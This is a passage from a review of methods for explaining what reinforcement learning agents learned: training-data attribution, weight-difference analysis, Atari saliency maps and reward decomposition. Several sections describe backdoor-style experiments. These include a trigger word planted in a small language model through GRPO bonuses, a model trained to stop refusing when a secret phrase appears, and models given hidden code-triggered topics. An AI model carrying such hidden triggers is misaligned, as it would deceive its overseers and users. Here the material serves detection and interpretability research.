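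To check the estimates, the researchers removed groups of records, retrained the agents with freshly collected data, and compared the measured effects with the predicted ones. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the groups in the right order and about 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the measured one. In both tasks, a simulated body learns to run.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
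|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Including the sampling effect made almost no difference. This fits Rege's result for small steps, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so the altered policy had just one round to collect different data. Liu and colleagues say that the sampling effect may matter more in other settings. The correlations are also low. Even the best scores only loosely match the measured order of the groups, though noise in the retraining may explain some of the mismatch.

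RL-IF's advantage over TracIn comes from following a record's effect through later training steps. In a moon-landing game, Liu and colleagues found records that seemed harmful within their own round but helped the agent in the long run, such as some that steadied the lander. They also found that scoring one round at a time tends to overrate records from late in an episode. Using RL-IF scores to discard harmful records cut the data needed to match ordinary training by 42.8 per cent on average across six tasks. Like the filtering results in *A Snapshot of Influence*, this is evidence about total reward. A method could identify bad training data quite well without identifying where a specific behaviour came from.

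### Tracing a planted behaviour

Researchers seldom know which training records taught a behaviour, so they have nothing to check an attribution against. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) therefore plants a behaviour in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and tests whether gradient methods can find its cause. For a language model, a rollout is one answer to a prompt. The planted behaviour is to reply to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT".

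The model first trained for 200 steps on ten examples of the pairing, so that it would sometimes produce the word. It then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several answers, or rollouts, to each prompt (here four) and rewards each one relative to the others. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts could receive an 8-point bonus if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should identify the rollouts that received the bonus. Nautiyal ran the experiment three times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance events in a run. At the end, the three models gave the planted reply to 100, 40 and 70 per cent of 20 test prompts.

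In an earlier, similar set-up, Nautiyal tested whether the bonus rollouts caused the behaviour by retraining the model without them. The retrained model gave the planted reply to 7, 3 and 6 fewer of the 20 test prompts on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. This is good evidence that the bonus rollouts strengthened the behaviour, and it does not rely on gradient scores. However, the bonus applied throughout training in these earlier runs, which is an important difference, and they predate the checks that Nautiyal later introduced to catch faulty runs.

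The main experiment tested several gradient methods, including a version of TracIn computed at saved checkpoints, a simplified version of TRAK, and GAS, which compares the directions of gradients and ignores their size. As a control, Nautiyal ranked the training steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour. Each method ranked all the rollouts, and its score is the share of bonus rollouts among its top N, where N is the total number of bonus rollouts.

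| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn at checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The gradient methods found about four times as many bonus rollouts as chance would. But the control, which used gradient size alone, found 4.2 to 4.5 times as many as chance and beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds.

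This happens because GRPO calculates its updates by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing the result by the spread of rewards in the group. If all four answers earn 0, their relative scores are all 0 and the group contributes no update. If one answer gets the bonus, the rewards might be 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the model learns from the whole group. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same relative scores, so the size of the bonus hardly matters. The bonus therefore created updates in steps that would otherwise have had few or none, and a method could find those steps just by detecting that the model had learned something in them.

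To see whether the methods could do more than that, Nautiyal looked only at the early steps in which the model had updated. Every method, including random ranking, came within about 0.03 of chance on those steps. No method could have done much better, because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient and so received the same score.

A second test gave each rollout its own gradient. The training logs did not include the answers' text, so Nautiyal generated new answers from a checkpoint saved at step 100 and tested whether the methods ranked those with QZXBT above those without it. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. By step 100, 82 to 93 per cent of the answers contained the word, so an answer without it was unusual for the model. Ranking answers by fluency, measured as the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, matched or beat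 every gradient method. On seed 2, fluency scored 0.724 and GAS scored 0.669.

After a statistical correction for fluency, the results depended on the seed. GAS scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds, and gradient size alone scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. When Nautiyal generated new answers from the same seed-1 model, the GAS score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is close to chance. With only one of these runs, someone could have published a positive result from the first set of answers on seed 1 or a negative one from seed 0.

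One result held on all three seeds. Nautiyal took the gradient for the word QZXBT alone and compared its direction with a target built from places where the word occurred in the model's real answers. The similarity was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With an artificial target that put the word at the start of a reply, the similarity was near zero or negative. Information about the behaviour may be present in the gradients but obscured by the other words of a long answer. Nautiyal treats this as a lead to follow up, since it rests on a single made-up word.

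The study is a small preprint by one independent researcher, with one model, one training algorithm and three runs. Some of its negative findings follow from the design, and the explanation for the success of gradient size is specific to how GRPO scales rewards, so PPO agents may behave differently. The study gives good reason to distrust any attribution result that lacks a size control and repeated runs, though it doesn't show that attribution fails in general. REVEAL-IT reports neither, and a size control would matter because its predictor works from the sizes of the weight changes.

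### Reading behaviour from the changed weights

Researchers who have the weights from before and after training can also study the difference directly, without using the records. Most of this work uses language models, because developers often publish both the original model and the trained one.

The difference might be easy to read if training changed only a few weights in one place. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measured how many weights change, using ten models and seven training algorithms. They count methods such as DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as reinforcement learning. In their main comparison of published models, reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, counting differences within 0.00001 as no change. Supervised finetuning,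 which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. The choice of algorithm matters less than these figures suggest, because supervised finetuning also changed few weights when the training answers resembled what the model would have written anyway, and DPO changed nearly all of them when the answers did not.

They also ran a test that REVEAL-IT lacks, retraining two models from the start while updating only the weights that had changed the first time. These models were almost identical to the fully trained ones and scored at least as well on the test questions. So training only the changed weights is enough to reproduce what the model learned.

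The number and location of the changed weights reveal little about the behaviour that training taught. In one model with about 8 billion weights, training changed 18.6 per cent of them, or roughly 1.5 billion, spread almost evenly over the layers. Which weights changed also depended partly on the starting model. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model separately on answers to mathematics problems and on a general set of preferred answers. Of the weights that changed with the mathematics data, 67 per cent also changed with the general data, compared with the 37 per cent expected by chance. If training on different data changes many of the same weights, a picture of where the changes occurred is a poor guide to what the model learned.

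Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for patterns in the difference instead of single weights. They subtract the old weight matrix from the new one and split the result into a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term detects one pattern v in the matrix's input and pushes the matrix's output in one direction u, with strength σ. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest terms from each of two matrices in every layer, which gives more than a thousand directions per model. To find out what a direction does, they run a million chat transcripts through the model and collect the ten that push it furthest each way along that direction. Another language model, GPT-5.1, then summarises these transcripts in at most ten words.

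They applied this to three chat models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and checked some of the labels against the models' behaviour. Qwen had 26 directions whose labels mentioned emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama two. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen included emoji in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. The method correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user, but the counts don't explain why OLMo used emoji four times as often as Llama. Qwen and Llama also had more directions about step-by-step answers than OLMo. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen used the word "first" in 77 per cent of its answers, Llama in 70 per cent and OLMo in 30 per cent.

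OLMo's training data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the labels with what the model had trained on. Emoji and poetry were rare in both the data and the labels. But political content made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the data and appeared in no label, and mathematics made up 5 to 8 per cent of the data but only 1.5 per cent of the labels. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that a topic can be present in the data without changing the model much, and point out that OLMo is poor at mathematics despite that training. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the labels hard to prove wrong. Around half to two-thirds of all labels contained the word "multilingual", so many labels probably give little information about any specific behaviour. The method also can't find a behaviour that never occurs in the transcripts.

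The size of a direction was again only a rough guide to its importance. One model was trained by reinforcement learning to stop refusing requests when a secret phrase appeared. A single direction cleanly separated prompts with the phrase from prompts without it, but it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a display limited to the top few would have left it out.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train the model to describe its own change in words. They made 4,760 altered versions of a model, each with a different favourite topic that it brings up only when a message begins with a certain code. One version, for example, steers its answers towards basketball. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 4,660 of these versions. With the adapter added, a version should name its topic when asked "What topic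 were you trained on?" On the remaining 100 versions, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for one model and 4.82 for another, according to a language model that compared them with the true topics. Without the adapter, the same question scored 1.21 and 1.12. (These are average scores for similarity, so they don't give the share of answers that were right.)

A second adapter learned to report the headline behind a set of news stories that a model had trained on, and scored 4.22 and 4.56. But each adapter worked only on the kind of change it had trained on. When Goel and colleagues swapped the two, the scores fell to between 1.08 and 1.25, about the same as without any adapter. Another adapter, trained to report the secret code instead of the topic, failed on all 100 test cases in each of five models. In this experiment, a reader could learn what a model tended to talk about but not when it would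 do so, and predicting an agent's next move requires knowing both.

All of these altered models came from supervised finetuning, and most of the changes were deliberately kept simple enough to describe with a few patterns. The changes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured after reinforcement learning were not that simple. Goel and colleagues also tried their topic adapter on models in which training could change every weight, and it still worked well for one model but noticeably worse for another. To build a similar tool for the household agent, researchers would have to train thousands of agents with known habits. They would also have to find a way to translate weight changes into sentences, since the agent's network outputs only actions.

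## Saliency maps of Atari agents

A saliency map needs no translation into game terms, unlike highlighted weights. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that play Atari games such as Pong and Breakout. They studied strong agents, agents still in training and agents in which they had planted a fault, and showed some of the maps to students.

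### Blurring one patch at a time

Each agent is a single network that serves as both actor and critic. It receives one frame at a time, reduced to 80 × 80 grey pixels, and keeps a memory of earlier frames. To measure how much a spot on the current frame matters, Greydanus and colleagues first blur the frame around it:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

I is the original frame and A is a blurred copy of it. M is a mask that is highest at the chosen spot and fades with distance, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame, blurred around the chosen spot. If the blur covers the ball in Pong, the network has less information about where the ball is. Earlier methods covered the spot with a grey square, but the network may react to the edges and colour that the square adds.

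The researchers then run the network again on the smudged frame and compare its outputs. For the policy, these are the logits, one number per action, which the network goes on to convert into probabilities. The saliency of the spot is half the squared change, added up over all the actions:

S_policy = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

For the critic's estimate of future reward, V, it is

S_value = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

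They repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame. They then enlarge the grid of results to the size of the screen and lay it over the game, in blue for the policy and red for the value.

An invented Breakout agent with three actions shows how the policy formula works and where it can go wrong:

| Blurred patch | Logits (left, stay, right) | Saliency | Probability of "left" |
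|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 | | 0.63 |
| Ball | 1.0, 0.5, 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Score display | 3.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.63 |

Greydanus and colleagues computed saliency from changes in the agent's logits because logits gave sharper maps than probabilities did. As a result, the score display gets a higher saliency than the ball, even though blurring the score display raises all three logits equally and leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Blurring the ball changes the agent's most probable action from left to right.

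### Strong agents and agents in training

Greydanus and colleagues made videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long, and noted what stood out. In Pong, the agent beat the built-in opponent over 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. After watching ordinary video, the researchers had thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They changed their minds when they saw the saliency maps, which were bright on the agent's own paddle as the ball approached and dim almost everywhere else, including on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this one predictable opponent. The dimness of the ball is weak evidence for this, because the blur affects only the current frame and the agent may remember where the ball was a moment ago.

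In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted a single alien before the agent shot at it, which suggested that the agent was aiming rather than just firing at the group. In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. The value map was fairly dark at first, then the far left of the wall lit up within about 20 frames and stayed lit for the next 70.

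Greydanus and colleagues also compared copies of each agent saved every ten million frames, from untrained to fully trained. The early Breakout maps were diffuse. Later, the policy map focused on the ball and paddle, and the value map on the upper left corner, where the agent tunnels through the bricks. Half-trained Space Invaders agents seemed to spray bullets upward, and their maps were bright on the shield in front of the agent's ship. Fully trained agents aimed at targets, including the high-value enemy ship at the top of the screen. The Pong maps changed only slightly.

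This sequence shows learning in terms of shields and aliens instead of weights, but it can't show which experiences caused the change. Also, all the frames came from games played by fully trained agents. An untrained agent would hardly ever open a tunnel, so its map of a tunnel shows how it would react to a scene it almost never sees.

Weitkamp et al. (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, to compare a fully trained agent with a half-trained one on the same frames. In a shooting game, the fully trained agent's maps were much brighter on the enemy saucers. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also tracks saliency through training, a 2021 study found that agents' maps came to resemble records of where human players look, and that this resemblance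 was associated with better play. Resembling human gaze makes a map easier to believe, but doesn't make it more faithful to how the agent chooses its actions.

### A planted cue and 31 students

For their test with people, Greydanus and colleagues built agents with a known fault. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame to encode a strong expert agent's most probable action. They then trained two sets of agents to imitate the expert, without learning from reward. One set saw these hints, while the control set saw random hint pixels and so had to use the ball, the paddle and the rest of the game. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart by watching them play. The saliency maps of the two sets differed clearly in all three games. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable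 Atari VCS*, point out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues checked their maps against a known answer.

The participants were 31 students at Oregon State University. They first watched plain videos of two agents playing Breakout, one that relied on the hints and one control agent, and answered several multiple-choice questions. Then they watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. One question asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of students:

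| Answer | Plain video | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| Agent that relied on the hints | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

The students also named the piece of visual information they thought each agent mainly used. For the hint-reliant agent, 21 named the ball after watching the plain video, and 21 named the hint pixels after seeing the maps. For the control agent, the number who named the ball fell from 13 to 10, probably because its maps highlighted the paddle, the ball and the bricks together. In their comments, students generally said they had changed their choice of the more robust agent because the other one attended mainly to "the green dots".

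The maps probably did help, but some of the improvement may come from watching a second time, because every student saw the plain videos first and no group watched them twice. Greydanus and colleagues also report no significance test, and their totals don't show how many students switched each way. If seven switched to the right answer and none switched away from it, random switching would produce a split at least that lopsided only about once in 64 tries. If twelve switched to it and five switched away, the chance would be about one in seven.

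The question about visual information also mostly tests whether people can read the map, since the map highlights the answer. The robustness question requires an inference, and 13 of the 31 people still didn't answer it correctly with the maps. Participants didn't have to predict any moves. Later experiments compared saliency maps with reward bars and added saliency maps to strategy summaries.

Hint pixels are an unusually easy fault to spot because they don't belong in the game. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a shortcut that uses an ordinary part of Pong. The built-in opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by the opponent's. The agents in the study scored well, and their saliency maps suggested sensible reasons for their moves. But when the researchers made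 the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how it played, the agents failed even to catch the ball. Most viewers would not have worried about a bright patch on the opponent's paddle, since a good player might well watch the opponent.

### Changing the game to test a claim

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers check what they infer from saliency maps. Among 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents based on these maps, all in 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with a further experiment. Eight of the 46 were from Greydanus and colleagues, and none of those eight came with a further experiment. Some claims were too vague for any experiment to refute, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

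Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in three parts: which object is salient, what the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour follows. They tested three claims of this form with Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. Changing the game's state in this way produces a real game frame, unlike blurring, which produces an image the game would never draw. They trained their own agents and used three kinds of saliency map: blur maps, gradient-based maps, and object maps, which are made by hiding one object at a time.

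The first claim was that a Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. Instead, the patch faded when the researchers moved the wall left and grew stronger when they moved it right. The pattern also changed when they reflected the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. These results are evidence against a general skill of aiming at tunnels, but the agent may still have learned to use a tunnel where it usually digs one. In that case, the map was right, but its readers generalised too far.

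The second claim was that an agent playing Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, uses the score to find its way. The score display was often as bright as the player in the saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or resetting it to zero every few steps. Each change affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but the brightness of the score display followed nearly the same course as before. With object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. All but one of these correlations are described in the text as statistically insignificant, though the appendix lists very small p-values for three of the four. Even the largest accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. The maps correctly identified the score display as something that affects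 the agent, but didn't show how the agent uses it or which changes would be fatal.

The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies to avoid them. In 1,000 frames of normal play, all five enemies tended to be brighter on the blur maps when they were closer, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. Distance and brightness probably varied together in normal play for some other reason, such as where in the maze the agent met the enemies.

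All three experiments measured how the saliency changed, but only the score experiment also measured how well the agent played. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves.

### Scrambling the weights

A more basic check is whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and redrew the map. A map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned. If the function is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, a gradient map shows the two weights, so the map must change when they do. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as two popular methods that failed this test. Adebayo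 and colleagues compared them to edge detectors, which outline the objects in any picture without any training.

A method can fail the test and still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that outline it. If it contains two objects, only one of which determines the right answer, the maps differ and guided backpropagation passes. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, also reject the comparison with edge detectors. Judging by eye, they found that guided backpropagation gave the best maps of Breakout and Seaquest agents, and that the maps looked different for well-trained and poorly trained agents.

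Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the randomization test on reinforcement learning agents. They used four Atari agents that choose actions by their Q-values, five methods that make maps by altering the input, and 1,000 states per game. They scrambled the layers one after another, starting with the output layer, and measured how similar each new map was to the original. Most of the maps changed considerably. The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when only the output layer was scrambled, which is a serious fault because that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice.

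To find the cause, Huber and colleagues tried two modifications. Covering the patch in black instead of blurring it made hardly any difference. Counting only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, rather than the changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the learned weights. They think the original formula picks up any general disturbance in the output, as it did for the score display in the invented Breakout example.

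### More selective maps, and forty chess players

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, had already proposed a formula that concentrates on the chosen action. Their method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much the chosen action's share falls when part of the input is removed. This is Δp. It then measures how much the removal changes the other actions relative to one another. This second quantity, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if their relative shares stay the same. The saliency combines the two:

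K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low. If the logits in the Breakout example were Q-values, blurring the ball would give Δp = 0.40, D = 0.09 and a saliency of 0.55. Blurring the score display would give Δp = 0, so its saliency would be 0.

The researchers tested these maps on forty chess players rated between 1600 and 2000, the level of a good club player. Each player tried to solve fifteen puzzles. Some puzzles had no map, and others had one made by SARFA, by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, or by an older method from Iyer and colleagues. The maps explained the move the chess program Stockfish would play.

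| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

Players did worse with either of the two older kinds of map than with no map. Puri and colleagues observed that the Greydanus maps often confused people by marking pieces irrelevant to the tactic. They describe the Iyer maps as slightly better than no map, which contradicts their figures. They give no margins of error, but if the 600 attempts were divided evenly, each percentage is based on about 150 attempts, and gaps of 16 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

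However, solving a puzzle is a different task from understanding an agent. Each puzzle has one correct move, so a map that highlights the pieces involved in it works as a hint. Gyevnar and Towers warn about explanations that give the answer away like this. The version of Stockfish used in the study also chose its moves by search and hand-written rules, so the players learned nothing about an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The study shows most clearly that an unselective map can mislead people who would have done better without it.

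Puri and colleagues also asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their marks better than the older methods' maps did. Huber and colleagues note that this measures agreement with human reasoning, which may differ from the program's.

To test whether a saliency map was faithful, Huber and colleagues hid the whole Atari frame and then uncovered it gradually, starting with the pixels the map marked as most important. If the map is faithful, the agent's original preference should return quickly, which gives a higher result. The table shows the results for the advantage of the chosen action, with the frame covered in black or with random noise. The random maps, which contain no information, are the baseline.

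| Game | Blur map, black | SARFA, black | Random map, black | Blur map, noise | SARFA, noise | Random map, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.07 | −1.52 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

When the test used black to hide parts of the image, SARFA did far better than the blur maps in every game. When the test used noise, SARFA did worse than a random map in every game, though the results varied widely from state to state. Huber and colleagues then made the SARFA maps with noise instead, which improved the results for noise but lowered those for black to about the random level. Such a map therefore shows how the agent reacts to one way of hiding things, and somebody has to decide which way is relevant. Puri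 and colleagues also acknowledge that SARFA can't show that an empty square matters, because it works by removing things.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment. One of the three tested claims in their survey is an example. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. To test this, they placed an extra pellet right beside a path the agent knew, and it went past without eating the pellet.

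Maps can also help engineers find faults that aren't apparent from the score. One of Rosynski and colleagues' agents scored more than 3,000 points at Seaquest and showed no sign of a problem in its play. But its maps were chaotic for the part of the network that estimates how good a situation is, and the researchers traced this to two programming errors. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that the maps of their weak Ms Pac-Man agents did not highlight the ghosts. They checked the rewards and found that the agents lost nothing when a ghost caught them. The missing penalty plausibly explains the maps, but the researchers don't report retraining the agents with a penalty to confirm it.

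Recent work has not yet provided a general way to check the maps. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can trace, for example, how the joystick affects each pixel. Their versions match the reference emulator exactly on all 64 supported games. Researchers can therefore test explanation methods on a complicated system whose workings are known, but this doesn't make the network of an agent that plays on the console any less opaque.

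## Saliency maps against reward bars: the four-group experiment

A saliency map can show that an agent reacts to an enemy on the screen. Reward bars show whether the agent expects to gain points by attacking that enemy or to lose them by going near it, which a saliency map doesn't show. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that tested both displays with 124 people who had no training in AI. A journal article, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), covers the experiment in more detail. The team worked at Oregon State University, and some members had helped develop the methods being tested. Dodge and Fern had worked on the blur-based saliency maps of Atari agents, and Fern and Juozapaitis had worked on reward bars.

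### Why the bars add up to the Q-value

Reward decomposition starts from a reward that is already a sum. In the soldier game, the reward for any move is

R(s, a) = R_villagers(s, a) + R_skeletons(s, a) + R_injury(s, a)

The Q-value is the average total of all the rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

Q(s, a) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen, R₀ is the reward for the current move, R₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. Each of these rewards has three parts, so one can collect all the villager terms, all the skeleton terms and all the injury terms. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, which gives

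Q(s, a) = Q_villagers(s, a) + Q_skeletons(s, a) + Q_injury(s, a)

Each Q-value on the right counts only one type of reward. The equation holds if all three use the same discount factor and predict rewards under the same policy. For example, Q_villagers has to predict the villager points the soldier will earn under its actual policy, which also depends on the rewards for skeletons and injuries.

Splitting the total can reveal a choice that the total hides. In this invented decision, the two actions have the same Q-value:

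| Reward type | Step north | Attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | +8 | +2 | +6 |
| Skeletons | +1 | +5 | −4 |
| Injury | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The bars show that stepping north protects the villager but leads to a worse injury and fewer dead skeletons. The totals alone hide this trade-off and can make the choice seem unimportant. The bars also help answer questions about other situations. For example, if the soldier wore armour that prevented all injuries and nothing else changed, the totals would be 9 and 7, and the soldier would step north.

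### From faster learning to explanation

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split the Q-value to design an agent made of simpler subagents, each with its own reward. Every subagent sends its Q-values to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. Russell and Zimdars reported that the whole agent reaches the best policy if the subagents learn by the SARSA algorithm, but not if each one uses ordinary Q-learning. With Q-learning, each subagent calculates its Q-values as if the next action will be the best one for its own reward, but the arbitrator may choose a different action.

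*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) describes one such failure. An agent moved around a small grid that contained gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster, and taking the treasure ended the game. A version that learned each reward component separately stopped just below the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. The treasure component predicted that the agent could still take the treasure later, while the gold component predicted that it would collect gold first. The sum of these predictions was higher for every move that postponed the treasure than for taking it. The researchers found the cause by looking at the separate values.

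Erwig, Fern and colleagues first used reward decomposition for explanation in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018). They subtract one action's bars from another's, which gives the "difference" column in the table above, and then look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In their test game, an agent collects fruit while avoiding lightning, with a reward type for each of eight fruits and one for lightning strikes. In one position, a single fruit gave moving right an advantage of 0.14 over moving left. The disadvantages totaled about 0.12, so that one bar was enough to explain why the agent went right. One reward type was enough in the vast majority of decisions.

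Designers have to choose the reward types before training, so nobody can add reward bars to a finished agent that learned a single total. The types also have to mean something to the viewer. An agent rewarded only for winning has just one reward type, so its display would show one bar per action.

### A tank, four targets and 14 decisions

Anderson and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. Each turn, it must attack an object in one of the quadrants. The objects are friendly or enemy forts, towns, cities and other tanks. The agent gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses points when friends or its own tank do. After destroying something, it moves to a new map but keeps the damage it has taken. Real-time strategy games inspired the design, but commercial ones are too complicated for a controlled experiment.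 StarCraft II, for example, offers about 10²⁶ possible actions, and in earlier studies people watching such games had missed the events that interested the researchers.

The agent had six reward types, such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged", with a small neural network for each. Each of the four possible targets had one bar per reward type, so the screen showed 24 bars. For the saliency maps, the researchers altered one property of one object at a time and measured how much a Q-value changed. For example, they turned a friend into an enemy, or raised and lowered an object's health by 30 per cent. This produced five saliency maps, one for each kind of property. Every altered scene was still a possible state of the game, unlike a blurred Atari frame.

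The 124 participants were students at Oregon State. The researchers excluded anyone studying computer science or who had taken a course in AI. About half the participants studied engineering, and 97 had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games. They came to the laboratory in 55 sessions of one to six people, and the researchers randomly assigned one of four displays to each session. The control group saw only the game and the score. The other three groups also saw the saliency maps, the reward bars or both. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply that the groups had 31, 31, 32 and 30 members.

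After a 20-minute tutorial, all participants worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. They then saw the agent's move and their group's explanation. Because the explanation came after the prediction, it couldn't reveal the answer, and participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations to a new map.

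At the end, participants described the steps in the agent's approach. The researchers scored each description out of 100, with 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies and not friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer observations and deducted a few for misunderstandings. Two researchers independently scored the same fifth of the answers and agreed about 90 per cent of the time. One of them then scored the rest.

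### Better descriptions with bars and maps together

People who saw both displays described the agent better than the control group did. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who saw bars with everyone who did not, and did the same for saliency maps. They report each result as an F value, the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. An F value depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect, so the results are easier to compare when converted to Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

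With two groups of n people each, the gap has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. The t statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, so t = d√(n/2), and for two groups F is the square of t. The degrees of freedom, df, are 2n − 2, or roughly 2n. Therefore F ≈ d² × df/4, and

d ≈ 2√(F/df)

The value of d also gives the number of people a new study with two groups would need. By the usual standard, a result is significant if the measured gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that 80 per cent of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, 2.80 in total. Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

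n ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Comparison | Result | d | People per group in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both displays against neither | F(1, 59) = 8.369, p = .005 | 0.75 | 28 |
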